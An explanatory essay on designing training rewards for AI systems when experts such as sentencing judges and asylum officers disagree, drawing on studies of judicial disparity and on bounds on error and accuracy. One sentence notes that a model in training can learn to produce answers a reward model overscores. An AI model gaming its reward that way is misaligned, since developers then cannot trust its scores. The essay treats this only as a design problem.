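# Reward design when expert normative judgments disagree

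## Answer keys, expert judgments and the kinds of disagreement

In reward design, developers decide what earns an AI system a high score during training. This is fairly easy in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check an answer against a key. There is no such key for whether a claimant deserves asylum, how long a prison sentence should be, or whether a restaurant kitchen breaks the health code. The nearest substitute is a qualified person's decision, but qualified people often decide the same case differently. How a reward should treat that disagreement is an open problem. Much of the relevant evidence comes from outside computer science, in studies of judges, asylum officers and inspectors.

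### How a reward trains a model

A language model writes by choosing one word or word fragment after another, according to probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a cycle for questions with checkable answers. The model generates several answers to each question, training adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and the cycle repeats with the same questions. The reward function is the rule that turns each answer into a number.

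What the training favours is an answer that scores above the average of its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the most widely known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the average reward of several answers to one question as the baseline. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

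Suppose the model gives four answers, and the one correct answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO with 16 answers per question, and their model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

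### Verifiable rewards and reward models

In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A grading program extracts the final number from the answer, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the grading program runs the model's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known (a unit test). Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards, and training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who took part in the work that coined the term, recalls that the team first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards. The two ideas differ slightly, because a ground-truth key holds one answer, while a unit test accepts any program that works, including programs nobody had thought of. This difference matters in law and ethics, where a key containing one officer's decision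 would reject other defensible decisions that a broader test could accept.

A request such as "explain opportunity cost" has no answer key. Developers instead collect human ratings or comparisons of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then use its scores in place of human judgments. However, the model being trained can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. Guo and colleagues therefore did not use reward models for mathematics or code, and in their last training stage they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. They name writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

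In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that developers favour verifiable rewards because they are cheap, need no human annotation and have been widely assumed to be hard to game. They also describe the spread of these rewards into medicine, science and open-ended writing. In law, *Closing the Loop* (2026) trains a model to turn statutes into programs, with a reward that measures, among other things, whether the program's exceptions mirror those of the statute. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) applies RLVR methods to moral dilemmas.

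*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, treats verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, which remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) argues that a measurable signal can still teach clinically inappropriate behaviour, since whether a prescription is correct may depend on whether someone first checked the patient's kidneys and allergies. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) uses no expert labels. Its developers invent small worlds of facts, rules and priorities, and a solver computes the right answer. Because no expert decides the answers, experts cannot disagree about them, but the method also supplies no answer key for real cases.

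### One file, two decisions

A normative label records an expert's judgment of what ought to be decided or done in a case, such as "grant asylum" or "violation". Such labels can also be derived from facts, by asking people whether certain features are present and letting a program apply the rule, but the results can differ from people's direct judgments. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with invented codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, using 2,000 images or texts per code and 20 labellers per item in each condition. One group said only whether features such as high sugar content were present, and the researchers derived the violations. The other group read the rule and judged violations directly. The second group found fewer violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing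 and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The labellers were paid online workers, not inspectors, so the size of the gap may not carry over to experts. Still, the gap is a reason to ask experts for the normative judgment itself rather than derive it from factual labels.

In an invented asylum file, a man says that an armed group in his home province threatened him twice. He said in his interview that the second threat came in May, but his written statement gives July. A doctor's letter describes an injury that fits his account. The law of the host country, also invented, grants asylum for a well-founded fear of persecution, unless the person could reasonably move elsewhere in his own country. Two qualified officers, Alder and Birch, read the file separately. Alder grants the claim and Birch refuses it.

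Suppose a model in training gives four answers on this file, three grants and one refusal. If the key is Alder's decision, each grant has an advantage of +0.58 and the refusal has −1.73. Using Birch's decision instead reverses the signs, so the direction of the model's update depends on which of them happened to get the file.

### Four sources of disagreement

Whether that is a defect in the key depends on why Alder and Birch differ. Perhaps Birch was tired and overlooked the doctor's letter. On another day he would have granted the claim, so his label misreports his own judgment. Errors from carelessness or mood are noise, and the remedy is to ask him again, or to ask more people and average their answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that giving the same person the same item twice can help to separate random error from real differences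 of outlook. It cites a count that found such a retest reported in only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that labellers contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though that is little direct evidence about trained adjudicators. Purely random errors are the less harmful kind for a reward, and mostly slow learning down.

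The officers may instead have read everything carefully and drawn different conclusions about what happened. Alder thinks frightened people mix up dates; Birch thinks the change from May to July shows the story was invented. There is a true answer here, because the second threat either took place or did not, and more evidence might reveal it, so the sensible response is to add to the file. If no more evidence is available, a reward could favor a well-judged probability that the story is true over a guess that happens to match one officer's. Harvey and colleagues call a case "impossible" when the data do not contain enough information to determine the label, and one of their remedies is to filter such data out. A developer can remove a case from a training file, but an asylum officer still has to decide the claim.

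Suppose next that both officers believe the man and agree that he would be safe in the capital, where he has no relatives and no trade. They may still disagree about whether he could "reasonably" move there. If neither the statute nor any earlier decision settles the point, the rule leaves the outcome open. In ordinary data labelling, developers can fix vague instructions by rewriting them, but they can't rewrite a statute, and its vagueness may be deliberate. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) note in *From Dissonance to Insights* that the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights worded it abstractly so that it could fit a wide range of situations. A single-answer reward, which treats one answer per case as correct, would punish a decision that the law permits in such a case. Developers could accept either outcome and score the reasons, or leave the case out.

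The remaining source of disagreement is values. Alder may hold that sending one person back to danger is far worse than admitting several who were never at risk, while Birch gives more weight to applying the limits evenly. They will give the same answers if asked again. Asking fifty more officers will show what values people in that office hold, but the majority label will then depend on who works there. Xu and Jurgens classify such variation as systematic, meaning that a model can learn it, but this doesn't settle whether a model should be rewarded for it. Either someone with the standing to decide whose values count must do so, or the reward has to represent the split.

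In practice, these sources of disagreement are hard to separate. An open rule lets an officer's values influence the decision, and a bare "grant" or "refuse" doesn't show how much each contributed. Xu, Santosh and colleagues tried to trace the causes of disagreement between two human-rights lawyers. The lawyers read the facts of 40 cases, predicted whether the court would find a violation, and highlighted the words that supported each prediction. Much of their disagreement came from missing legal context. For example, the task named only "Article 6", although that article has several parts that raise different questions. Some disagreements that seem to reflect different outlooks may therefore come from a badly posed question, which is the easiest cause to fix.

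### Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* distinguishes three quantities. Inconsistency is the probability that two randomly chosen adjudicators would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the governing rules do not require one outcome. Error is the share of decisions that conflict with the outcome the rules require. Only inconsistency is defined by decisions alone, and it can be bounded but not determined exactly when each case goes to a single judge.

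One of Fischman's examples shows that inconsistency can be a very misleading measure of quality. Two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so their inconsistency is zero. When a third judge joins who decides every case correctly, two of the three possible pairs disagree about every case, but the error rate falls. A developer who chose between the two courts by how uniform their labels were would choose the original court, which was always wrong.

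Counting errors requires a view on whether hard cases have right answers. Fischman describes three. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines an answer, even though judges do not always follow it. H. L. A. Hart held that the law is clear and binding in most cases but occasionally does not settle the answer. The legal realists, a loose group of mostly American lawyers active from the 1920s, thought that rules seldom settle a case and that judges have wide discretion. They disagree partly about what counts as law. If law includes moral principles, as Dworkin thought, there is more material from which to derive a single answer than if it consists only of legal texts.

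Each view treats Birch's dissenting label differently. For Dworkin, if two adjudicators reach opposite decisions on the same file, at least one is wrong. A correct key exists in principle, but a majority vote may not find it, because the dissenter may be right. For Hart, if the rule is clear, Birch or Alder has erred, but if the file lies in the open margin, both have used a discretion the law gives them. A key could then be sound for most files and arbitrary for the rest, and it is hard in practice to tell which are which. For the realists, the label reflects the adjudicator at least as much as the case. It could still be useful for training, since many realists, Fischman notes, thought outcomes were predictable even where rules were not decisive. A model could learn to match such labels very well, but its score would measure prediction, not legal correctness.

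Even a single officer's label can hide that officer's own doubt about the right answer. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, considers a judge who knows all the facts and law but is unsure which theory of judging is correct. Cox argues that she should not always follow the theory she finds most likely, because a mistake in the case may be far more serious under a less likely one. If so, an officer who recorded "grant" may have thought refusal was more likely to be right. Cox also stresses that lawyers widely agree about ordinary cases, which is a fair point against the realists. But developers are most likely to have court decisions, and Fischman cautions that the disputes that reach a judge are not a random sample of all disputes.

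### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same label. It can flatter them. Suppose Alder and Birch each decide the same 100 files:

| | Birch grants | Birch refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder grants | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Alder refuses | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 84 files, so raw agreement is 84% and the inconsistency between them is 16%. But two officers who each refused 90% of claims at random would already agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, asks how much of the remaining room they fill:

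kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each officer had granted half the files, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. The two human-rights lawyers had an average kappa of 0.24 on the words they highlighted, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. That is low, although picking out the same words is harder than reaching the same verdict.

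Harvey and colleagues found no settled kappa threshold for "good" agreement, and they warn that agreement does not establish validity, since labellers can share a misreading. A more immediate problem for reward design is that a single-answer reward is based on raw agreement. If Birch's decisions were the answer key, a model that refused every claim without reading the file would be right 90 times in 100, with a kappa of zero, while Alder, who read every file, would be right 84 times.

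## Sentencing judges given the same files

The asylum officers Alder and Birch could only grant or refuse a claim. A judge who sends someone to prison also has to choose the length of the sentence, so two judges can agree that a defendant deserves prison and still differ by many years. In the United States, Congress considered such disagreements serious enough to restrict judges' discretion by law. Researchers have measured these disagreements on paper files and in real cases, before and after the restriction.

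### Fifty judges sentence by post

In 1974, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, with very little review by higher courts. That spring, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont (the Second Circuit) agreed to sentence the same defendants by post. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports the results. Each judge received up to thirty presentence reports, which probation officers prepare on a defendant's crime and background. Twenty of these were real reports with the names and dates changed, and the researchers chose them to resemble the courts' ordinary work.

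The widest range came in Case 1, where a jury had convicted a union official of extortionate lending and tax offences. The most lenient judge gave him three years in prison, and the most severe gave him 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In Case 2, a young man had pleaded guilty to bank robbery, and the judges' sentences ranged from five to 18 years. In both cases at least six judges imposed 15 years or more and at least six others imposed five years or less, so a few eccentric judges do not explain these ranges. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not agree on whether the defendant should go to prison.

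Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in 13 of the cases and found that only two were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient. One judge with an average rank close to the middle gave the lightest sentence in one case and the second heaviest in another. Judges with more than five years on the bench disagreed about as widely as newer ones. The Brooklyn judges also disagreed about as widely. Their court normally had them consult two colleagues before sentencing, but the experiment left out this step.

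The researchers used the remaining ten files to try to trace the disagreement to particular questions. Each file had two versions, which differed, for example, in whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or was addicted to heroin, and half the judges received each version. The judges disagreed about how much some of these facts should matter, but the spread of sentences was about as wide for one version as for the other. The researchers concluded that settling such points would do little to narrow the spread. A developer probably couldn't remove much of the disagreement in labels like these with one clarifying instruction.

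### What a paper file leaves out

An obvious objection to the experiment is that no lawyers argued before the judges, no defendant stood in front of them, and nobody went to prison. Partridge and Eldridge thought the missing defendant mattered less than the missing consequences. A defendant who makes a good impression would probably get lower sentences from every judge, which wouldn't change the spread. But judges surely take more care when a real person's liberty is at stake, and a few of the sentences they mailed back were unlawful. The researchers replied, reasonably but indirectly, that the spread was just as wide among experienced judges dealing with familiar crimes, who had their own past sentences to guide them.

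Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) note in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the instructions did not tell the judges whether to allow for early release. At the time, a prisoner could become eligible for parole after a third of the sentence, so one judge might write "15 years" and another "five years" with the same time in prison in mind. A scholar who led a reanalysis of the data concluded that much of the apparent difference came from such assumptions. Some of the spread therefore came from a badly posed question, like the one about "Article 6" put to the human-rights lawyers.

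A later study removed this ambiguity. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) describe interviews with 264 federal judges across the country in late 1979. Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders, described by seven facts such as age, criminal record and the sum of money involved, and said how long each should actually serve. The judges still disagreed. Among the 208 judges in the main analysis, the features of the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison time. Most of the rest came from differences between the judges, which took more than one form.

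### Severity, reactions and mood

Suppose two judges, Cedar and Elm, each sentence a robbery file and a fraud file. A year later they sentence both again, with the names changed so that they do not recognise them. The sentences, in months, are invented:

| | Robbery, first time | Robbery, second time | Fraud, first time | Fraud, second time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 70 | 74 | 47 | 49 | 60 |
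| Elm | 42 | 54 | 45 | 51 | 48 |

Cedar's average sentence is 12 months longer than Elm's, which is a difference in general severity. That difference alone would make her sentence 12 months longer for each crime, but she averages 24 months more for the robbery (72 against 48) and the same for the fraud (48 each). So the judges also react differently to particular kinds of case, because Cedar thinks robbery is much worse than fraud and Elm does not. Elm also gave 42 months for the robbery and later 54 for the same facts. This variation within one judge might come from mood, fatigue or the case he heard just before.

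In the study by Clancy and colleagues, general severity explained 21% of the variation in prison time, and the judges' different reactions to features of the case explained a further 22.8%. About half of that 22.8% concerned the type of crime, because judges disagreed about how much worse a bank robbery is than a fraud. Each judge saw each scenario only once, so these figures include variation within a judge, and some of the smaller reactions may be little more than chance. General severity had a larger role here than in Partridge and Eldridge's results, but in both studies a scale from lenient to harsh misses much of the disagreement. For fines, each judge's general level explained 38% of the variation and the features of the case only 4%.

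Each component needs a different correction in training data. If a developer knows which judge gave each label, subtracting that judge's average removes differences in general severity. Learning how a judge reacts to robbery or fraud requires many decisions by that judge on each kind of case. Measuring variation within a judge requires the judge to sentence the same case again, which courts have no reason to arrange, and court records normally contain only a single sentence from one judge.

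### Real cases and the sentencing guidelines

The best answer to the objection about paper files comes from real cases. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, judges in the same courthouse should therefore receive similar defendants, so differences in their average sentences should come from the judges rather than the cases. Anderson and colleagues applied this method to 77,201 cases from 26 court offices. In 1986–87, the expected difference between two judges' average sentences was 4.9 months, or about 17%.

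So judges also differ when the defendants are real and lawyers argue. The 4.9-month figure looks small beside the 17-year range in Case 1, but it compares averages over whole caseloads, including dismissals and acquittals, which count as zero months. For Cedar and Elm, the same method would give a difference of 12 months, even though they are 24 months apart on robbery and agree on fraud. The figure therefore mostly reflects how severe judges are overall, and a defendant could face a much larger gap in a particular case.

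By then Congress had already passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created a commission to write binding guidelines. Marvin Frankel, a judge who helped organise the 1974 experiment, was perhaps the most influential critic of unchecked sentencing. The guidelines took effect in November 1987 and centre on a grid of 258 boxes. The judge scores the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the defendant's criminal record on the other, and the box where they meet gives a range whose top is only 25% above its bottom. A judge could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

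Anderson and colleagues found that the expected difference between two judges fell to 3.9 months in 1988–93, or about 11% of the average sentence. The percentage fell proportionally more than the number of months because the average sentence had risen from 29 months to 35. The guidelines probably do not explain the whole decline, because Congress had also introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. The researchers suspect that the minimums contributed substantially.

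### After the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007 limited the power of appeals courts to reject sentences outside the guidelines' range, and let judges depart from the range because they disagreed with the guidelines' policy.

The differences among judges then grew. The working paper *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their sentencing judges. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (roughly, harsher than five colleagues in six) added 2.6 months to a sentence. After the 2007 decisions, such a judge added 5.3 months. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected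 difference between two randomly chosen judges rose from about 2.9 months to 6.0. These figures use the same unit as the earlier 4.9 and 3.9 months but come from a different sample and method, so the doubling is more reliable than any comparison with the 1980s.

In the published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang again found a doubling, and also that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimum charges appeared to depend on which judge had the case. This complicates using sentences as labels, because a recorded sentence may partly reflect a prosecutor's choice.

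The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, reached a similar conclusion in 2012, reporting that sentences increasingly depended on the judge. Yang objects that it did not adjust for differences between judges' caseloads. The Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges in 30 cities with the average in their own city, which avoids confusing differences between judges with differences between regions. According to VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*, the differences between judges had grown in 25 of those cities. The Commission adds that the growth slowed after 2011.

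### Whether uniform sentences were better sentences

The argument for uniform sentencing is that a defendant's years in prison should not depend on which judge is assigned the case by chance. But people who accept this still disagree about what is wrong with unequal sentences. Fischman explains that some regard unequal treatment of equally guilty people as an injustice in itself, while others think it shows only that at least one of the sentences was wrong. On the second view, making sentences equal is an improvement only if it moves them towards the right one, and Fischman's example of a court whose two judges always err in the same way shows that equal sentences can both be wrong.

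Critics of the guidelines argued that this is what happened. They said the guidelines made sentences too severe, stopped judges from considering facts that mattered, and moved discretion to people whom the public seldom sees. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an undercover agent who decides how much of a drug to buy from a suspect, and so helps to set the sentence. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, which Yang cites, 75% said that the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges have a stake in their own discretion, but they also see the defendants. A commentator quoted by the legal news service Law360 argued that the disparity in the years after *Booker* came mainly from judges who wanted to be more lenient than overly severe guidelines.

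None of the studies can settle this, because they measure the spread of sentences and have no independent record of the right ones. A narrower spread is easily mistaken for more accurate sentencing, as an early evaluation by the commission shows. In 1991 the commission compared sentences from before and after the guidelines, grouping cases by the factors that the guidelines treated as relevant. It found less disparity, but Anderson and colleagues point out that this merely confirmed that judges were following the guidelines more closely once they had to.

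### What a reward learns from a number

When the label is a number, a reward can give partial credit for being close, and the developer has to decide how closeness counts. The question arises in practice, for example in JPO, a method of training models on court decisions that includes a reward for sentence length. Suppose that five judges have sentenced one file to 12, 14, 30, 48 and 96 months (again invented). Each time the file comes up in training, one of the five sentences serves as the answer key. Three common rewards are:

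- squared error: reward = −(answer − label)²
- absolute error: reward = −|answer − label|
- tolerance band: reward = 1 if the answer is within 3 months of the label, otherwise 0

Under squared error, the best answer is the mean, 40 months, because its total distance to the higher labels equals its total distance to the lower labels. Under absolute error, raising the answer by a month gains a point for every label above it and loses a point for every label below it, so the best answer is the median, 30 months, where the two balance. A tolerance band counts only the labels within a set distance of the answer, so the best answer lies in the densest cluster. Any answer from 11 to 15 months is within that distance of both 12 and 14.

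| Model's answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Labels within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 1,681 | 27.4 | 2 of 5 |
| 30 months | 1,052 | 23.6 | 1 of 5 |
| 40 months | 952 | 25.6 | 0 of 5 |

From the same five judges, the model learns to answer 13, 30 or 40 months, depending on a formula that a developer may have picked for convenience. Squared error gives an extreme judge more influence than the other two rewards do. If the harshest judge had given 156 months instead of 96, the mean would rise from 40 to 52, while the median and the cluster would stay the same. All three rewards also treat a month too many as no worse than a month too few, which many people would reject for prison sentences. If each extra month were penalized three times as heavily as each missing one, the best answer under absolute error would fall from 30 months to 14.

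These results assume that training maximises the average reward, which GRPO does not always do because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. Suppose the model gives two answers, 39 and 41 months. If the label is 96, the squared-error rewards are −3,249 and −3,025. If the label is 48, they are −81 and −49. GRPO rescales both pairs to advantages of −1 and +1, so the label of 96 raises the answer no more than the label of 48 does. Three of the five labels are below 39 and lower the answer, while the other two raise it. Training with squared error would then move the answer from the mean towards the median, which the developer may not have intended.

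The 1974 sentences show how much the choice of reward can matter with real judges. It hardly matters for the bank robbery, where the mean prison term is 10.4 years, the median is 10, and 16 of the 48 judges gave exactly 10. It matters more in Case 6, which involved a businessman who had filed false tax returns. His 48 prison terms ranged from three months to three years, with a median of 12 months and a mean of about 16, although no judge gave a term between 12 and 18 months. If the reward has a tolerance of one month, the best answer is 12 months, which matches 14 judges. If the tolerance is three months, the best answer is nine months. No judge gave that term, but it is within three months of 26 of the 48 sentences because it lies halfway between the six-month and one-year terms.

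## Asylum judges and the highest accuracy an answer key allows

Outside an experiment, a defendant gets only one judge, so the studies of real sentences could only compare judges' averages. An asylum claim also gets only one judge, but the label is simpler because the judge either grants asylum or does not. This makes it possible to calculate, from the judges' grant rates, limits on how often they disagree and how well any model could match their decisions.

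### Different odds in the same building

Someone who applies for asylum in the United States without first facing deportation goes to an asylum officer, the job that Alder and Birch do. If the officer does not grant the claim and the applicant has no other lawful status, the case passes to an immigration judge. Appeals go to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court of appeals. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed decisions from all four levels:

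| Level | Decisions | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 884 asylum officers | 133,000 | seven years |
| 225 immigration judges | 140,000 | four and a half years |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | 126,000 | six years |
| Federal courts of appeals | 4,215 | 2004 and 2005 |

The officers' decisions all concerned people from eleven countries that produce many refugees. At the first two levels, a clerk assigns each application at random, so colleagues in the same office can be compared, as the sentencing judges could. The researchers also compared decisions on applicants of a single nationality, where differences in nationality can't explain different results.

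The differences were still enormous. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. These two judges were extreme, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. (If the average were 40%, that would mean below 20% or above 60%.)

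Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that the chance of success varied with the quality of the applicant's lawyer, the judge's gender and the judge's earlier career. The variation with lawyer quality could reflect differences in the case files, because a better lawyer may bring out facts that the judge needs, but the judge's gender and career have nothing to do with the applicant.

### What two grant rates reveal

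The two Miami judges must disagree about at least 83% of Colombian claims, because one grants 5% and the other 88%. But similar rates don't imply agreement. Alder and Birch each granted 10 of the same 100 files, and they disagreed about 16. Fischman gives the example of two judges who each decide for the plaintiff half the time. They may choose the same half of the cases or opposite halves, or they may both be tossing coins.

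Grant rates do, however, set limits on disagreement. Suppose one judge grants a share p₁ of the claims and another a share p₂, and both would grant a share b. The first judge alone grants p₁ − b and the second alone grants p₂ − b, so they disagree about p₁ + p₂ − 2b of the claims. The overlap b cannot be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It cannot be below zero either, and if the rates add up to more than 100%, it must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Putting in the largest and smallest possible overlaps gives:

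|p₁ − p₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of (p₁ + p₂) and (2 − p₁ − p₂)

One of Fischman's pairs has grant rates of 20% and 35%. If the more generous judge grants everything that the stricter one grants, they disagree about only 15% of the claims. If they never grant the same claim, they disagree about 20% + 35% = 55%. (The article gives this upper figure as 45%, but that is the share of claims that both judges refuse.)

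The range is wide, and there is no direct way to find the true figure in courts where one judge hears each case. US Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their disagreements can be counted. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Based on these rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%. Fischman thinks judges are likely to disagree at close to the minimum rate when all the cases come from one area of law, since they will tend to agree on which cases are stronger. That seems reasonable for asylum, but grant rates can't confirm it.

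Dividing the cases by type can narrow the range of possible disagreement, and Fischman shows that it never widens it. Suppose two judges hear claims that are half political and half religious. One judge grants 80% of the political claims and 20% of the religious ones, and the other does the reverse. Both grant half of their claims overall, so the lower limit on disagreement based on overall rates is zero. Within each type, however, their rates differ by 60 points, so they must disagree about at least 60% of the claims. A court could therefore push its judges towards the same overall grant rate and leave most of their disagreement in place.

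### Seven judges and the least possible error

The same method works for a whole court. Fischman's invented court has seven judges with equal caseloads, who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. The inconsistency, averaged over all pairs of judges, lies between 21% and 50.5%. It is 21% if all seven rank the claims in the same order and disagree only about how strong a claim must be to be granted.

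Suppose that every claim has one right answer, as Dworkin thought, and that the right answer is "grant" in a share t of them. A judge who grants a share p must then be wrong in at least |t − p| of the claims. If t is 30%, the seven judges are wrong in at least 20%, 10%, 5%, 0%, 5%, 20% and 30% of claims respectively, an average of 12.9%. No other value of t gives a lower average, because 30% is the median grant rate and the median minimizes average absolute error, as it did for sentences. If caseloads were unequal, the median would weight each judge by the number of claims decided.

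So if every claim has a right answer, at least 12.9% of this court's decisions are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since the median judge may grant the right number of claims but grant the wrong ones.

If the law leaves some claims open, judges can differ about those without error. Suppose the law requires a grant in 20% of claims and a refusal in 60%, and leaves the remaining 20% open. A judge with any grant rate between 20% and 40% might then never be wrong. The judges at 10% and 50% must still be wrong in at least 10% of claims, and the judge at 60% in at least 20%, which averages 5.7% over the seven. Repeating the calculation for other shares gives a curve:

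| Share of claims the law leaves open | Least possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0% |

Fischman calls this the indeterminacy-error curve. Given the judges' grant rates, the possible combinations of indeterminacy and error are those on or above the curve. People who disagree about whether hard cases have right answers can accept the same curve and choose different points on it. Someone who believes these judges never make mistakes has to accept that the law leaves at least half of the claims open.

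### Chinese claims in New York

Fischman then applied the method to real decisions from the immigration court in New York. To make the judges' caseloads as similar as possible, Fischman included only Chinese applicants in 2003. The analysis leaves out people who claimed asylum only as a defence against deportation, because many of them were in detention and their cases may not have gone to judges at random. An asylum officer had already declined to grant each of the remaining 2,593 claims, so the strongest claims were probably missing.

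Claims that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned counted as not granted. Applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a strict judge, so excluding these claims would have made strict judges look more generous than they were. A developer who trains only on completed decisions would introduce the same bias.

Among the 27 judges with at least 50 of these claims, the lowest grant rate was 2% and the highest 89%, with the rest spread fairly evenly between them. Two of these judges picked at random would disagree about a random claim at least 28.8% of the time and at most 51.7%. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law left 20% of the claims open, at least 10% were wrong. The decisions could all be right only if the law left at least 84% of the claims open. Fischman notes an unresolved problem with how the draft computes statistical uncertainty,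 but with so many decisions this matters much less than how far apart the lower and upper limits are.

All the judges would therefore agree on at most 16% of the claims. Developers sometimes handle disagreement by keeping only the items on which every labeller agrees. Here they would have to discard at least 84% of the claims, and they could not tell which ones, because only one judge decided each claim.

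Fischman suggests that the spread may arise because judges read the phrase "well-founded fear of persecution" differently, or because some believe applicants more readily than others. The error in these figures therefore includes mistakes about facts, such as whether a threat took place, as well as mistakes about law.

How to improve the decisions depends on where the court lies on the curve. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and more independent appeals but reject quotas for grants, which would make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. Stephen Legomsky, another legal scholar, expected such reforms to achieve only marginal improvements, partly because he thought the law leaves many asylum cases open. Training can correct a judge who misreads the law, but it can't make judges more accurate on cases where the law gives no answer. Similarly, a developer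 who pays for more careful labels can reduce labelers' mistakes but can't make the labels more accurate on questions that have no settled answer.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a developer uses these New York decisions as an answer key. A model reads each claim without knowing which judge will decide it, and earns a reward for matching the decision. Whatever method it uses, it will grant some overall share of the claims, q. Against a judge who grants a share p, it must be wrong at least |q − p| of the time, just as a judge must be wrong at least |t − p| of the time when a share t of claims deserve asylum. Because judges receive claims at random, the model's overall rate of mismatches is at least the weighted average

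w₁|q − p₁| + w₂|q − p₂| + … + wₙ|q − pₙ|

where each w is the share of claims that go to that judge. This is the earlier error calculation with q in place of t, and it too is smallest at the median judge's grant rate. For the invented court the minimum is 12.9%, so no model can match more than 87.1% of the decisions. For the New York claims it is about 20%, so no model can match more than about 80%.

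This limit is an accuracy ceiling, the highest rate at which any predictor that sees only the case can match the decision of a randomly assigned expert. It applies to people as well as models, so even a lawyer who knew the right answer to every claim would score at most 80% against this key. The ceiling, unlike the error rate, doesn't depend on whether claims have right answers, so Dworkin and the legal realists would have to accept the same figure.

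The true ceiling may be well below 80%. The best possible answer to a claim is the one most of the judges would give, and its chance of matching a randomly assigned judge equals the share of judges in that majority. In the invented court, grants might be spread so evenly that every claim would get a grant from only two or three of the seven judges. The best model would then refuse every claim and be right 67.1% of the time. That court's ceiling could be anywhere from 67.1% to 87.1%. The New York judges granted roughly half of their claims, so their ceiling could in principle be little more than 50%. To find the true value, a developer would need several judges to decide the same claims independently, as the fifty judges did in the 1974 sentencing experiment.

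A developer who does not know the ceiling can easily misread a score. A model that matches 78% of the New York decisions would be close to the best possible result, though it may look mediocre beside one that solves 95% of a set of mathematics problems. A score of 95% on the New York claims would be suspicious, because the model could not have reached it from the claims alone.

### What a judge's name adds

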